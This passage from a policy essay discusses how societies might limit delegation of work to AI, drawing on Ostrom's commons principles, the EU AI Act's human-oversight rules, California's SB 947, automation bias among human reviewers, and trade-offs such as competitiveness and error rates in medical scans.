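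A permit scheme for human control would have to cover something closer to the loss of control itself. A region with 40 hospitals might issue ten permits, each allowing one hospital to operate without staff who could manage for a week if the AI failed. The hospitals where such staff cost the most would buy the permits. But all ten might end up in one city, leaving it with no hospital able to cope with a failure. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and that trading is never the best option when the goods' benefits are independent. A nurse in another city is a poor substitute for one nearby, and a retail buyer cannot replace either nurse. The region would need separate permits for each place and occupation, which would leave few hospitals to trade with one another.

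### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Caps and permits rely on a government to set and enforce them. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin argued that shared resources need either this kind of authority or private owners. A herder who adds a cow to a common pasture keeps all the proceeds but bears only a small part of the harm from overgrazing. Every herder therefore adds cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would fail, and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws.

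The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users can often manage such resources themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the alpine meadow than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows. Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey, and drew up eight principles that the lasting arrangements shared. The table applies them to limits on delegation.

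| Ostrom's principle | In a profession, school system or city | In a world market |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Licences, enrolment or residence show whom the rules cover | Fails, because new sellers and users can appear anywhere |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A school can ban AI for essays and allow it for translation | Hard, because a single rule must fit very different countries |
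| A say for most people affected | Members, parents or residents can attend meetings and vote | Fails, because no body gives everyone a say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Colleagues, teachers or local inspectors can watch the work | Mostly fails, because firms can hide how they make decisions |
| Penalties that start small | A warning can come before a fine or the loss of a licence | Weak, because powerful countries can ignore penalties |
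| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A tribunal or school board can hear complaints | Weak, because cases between countries are slow |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Possible where the law grants it | Depends on every government involved |
| Smaller bodies within larger ones | Schools belong to districts, and districts to states | Possible through treaties |

Professions probably come closest to meeting all eight, and lawmakers have begun to give them rules to enforce. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state has banned lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Professionals have a financial interest in reserving work for themselves, so patients and clients should have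 a say in such rules.

A school system can control AI use in its classrooms and exams, but not at home. The experiments with AI subscriptions suggest that it might also find parents willing to accept limits. A city can set rules for its own hospitals and offices but has little power over an online shop abroad.

Ostrom's main cases each involved 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a shared resource, and she did not claim that her principles would scale to the whole world. The agreement to protect the ozone layer shows that global limits are possible, but only a few companies made the harmful chemicals, whereas millions of firms can delegate to AI. Governments could more easily regulate the few vendors that supply most of the models, but a vendor seldom knows whether anyone at a customer's firm can still overrule its product.

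### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. The original Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

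These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to technical standards and official guidelines not being ready. But the delay also gives employers and banks another 16 months to become dependent on AI before the duties apply.

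Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which is narrower than protecting collective control. Choosing suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer could still leave all its purchasing to an agent. Even where the article applies, a firm can make little use of a stop button if it no longer employs anyone who can do the work.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system in deciding to discipline or fire an employee (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must discard any output that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and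 the contact details of someone who can explain the decision.

An analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) describes the kind of case lawmakers had in mind. A computer system dismissed a man named Diallo because a previous manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in the system. The new manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to find the cause.

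SB 947 would not have protected the retailer's eight buyers, because a person, their employer, decided to replace them. Starting in January 2027, another new law, SB 951, will require employers that announce mass layoffs because of automation to list the jobs affected and the functions that machines will take over, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The state will publish summaries, which could help researchers track delegation, although eight layoffs would probably be too few to qualify as a mass layoff.

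### Whether the person decides or only signs

An earlier version of SB 947 required a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" whenever an automated system had assisted the decision. In the final law, the reviewer may rely on the same data as the system. If software flags a driver as too slow based on her delivery times, a reviewer could look at those times, agree, and approve her dismissal without asking about the roadworks on her route.

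Employers also have room to avoid the duty. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", though employers who used a system must prove that they either did not rely primarily on it or followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A proper review that takes a manager ten hours at $60 an hour would cost $600, more than the penalty. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may be a stronger deterrent.

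Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a legal analysis of the AI Act, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on developers and neglects system design and the setting of use, both of which can cause the bias. A reviewer who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, whatever her training. She may also build little skill, like the management consultants who handed their analysis to AI.

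Laux and Ruschemeier do not measure how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations. An approval rate cannot show this either, because someone who approves 99 recommendations in 100 may be a careful reviewer of a very good system. Inspectors could find out by secretly adding 20 wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue. A reviewer who catches 17 of them is making her own decisions, while one who catches only two is mostly approving whatever the system recommends. Neither Article 14 nor SB 947 requires such a test.

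### Competition between countries and firms

As with a tax on delegation, the most serious objection to limits is that firms and countries that accept them may lose business to those that do not. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* describes a 2025 campaign in which the California Chamber of Commerce warned that too much regulation would make the state's AI industry less competitive. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a similar national security argument, that a country that restrains its AI may fall behind its adversaries. They also cite an estimate that regulation slowed American growth by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012. That estimate covers all regulation, so it is weak evidence about any single AI rule.

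Countries may also choose wrongly between a tax and a cap when each acts alone. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, models governments that respond to one another's policies. If their uncertainties are independent, each compares how steeply its own benefits and costs rise and ignores the effect on its neighbours. A harm that rises steeply for the world may rise only gently for any one country, so every government might sensibly choose a tax even though a common cap would serve them all better.

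This objection is weaker where the benefit of a limit is local. A city whose hospitals can work without AI is safer even if no other city takes the same precaution. Pupils compete mainly with others who sit the same exams, so a school system that controls both lessons and exams can, on its own, end much of the race to use AI. It would find it harder to protect pupils who apply to universities abroad. SB 947 leaves room for local limits by letting cities adopt stricter rules and letting unions waive the law in contracts that protect workers from algorithmic management. This is close to the local rule-making that Ostrom recommended.

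Countries can also differ for some time in how far they adopt AI. In an OECD survey that ITPro cites, 90 per cent of American managers said their firms used at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. The figures do not show whether lower use harmed Japanese firms. For software and other products that sell worldwide, the objection remains strong, and limits probably need either an agreement among the main producing countries or rules that also cover imports.

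### The cost of blocking useful delegation

A limit that works locally can still prevent people from using AI well. Newsom vetoed a broader version of the California law in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom objected to burdens on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He also feared that a restriction on customer ratings would stop employers from using automated tools to reward good workers. The law he signed in 2026 leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, so it burdens employers less and protects fewer people.

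In medicine, reserving decisions for people could lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year, and an AI system would make 200 errors reading them while doctors working alone would make 500. Reserving every scan for doctors would cause 300 more errors a year. If doctors instead read a random tenth of the scans alone and the AI read the rest, there would be 50 + 180 = 230 errors. That would keep doctors in practice with 30 more errors than AI alone, a tenth of the increase from reserving every scan. The hospital could reduce errors further by having the AI check the doctors' scans after they had recorded their conclusions but before treatment began.
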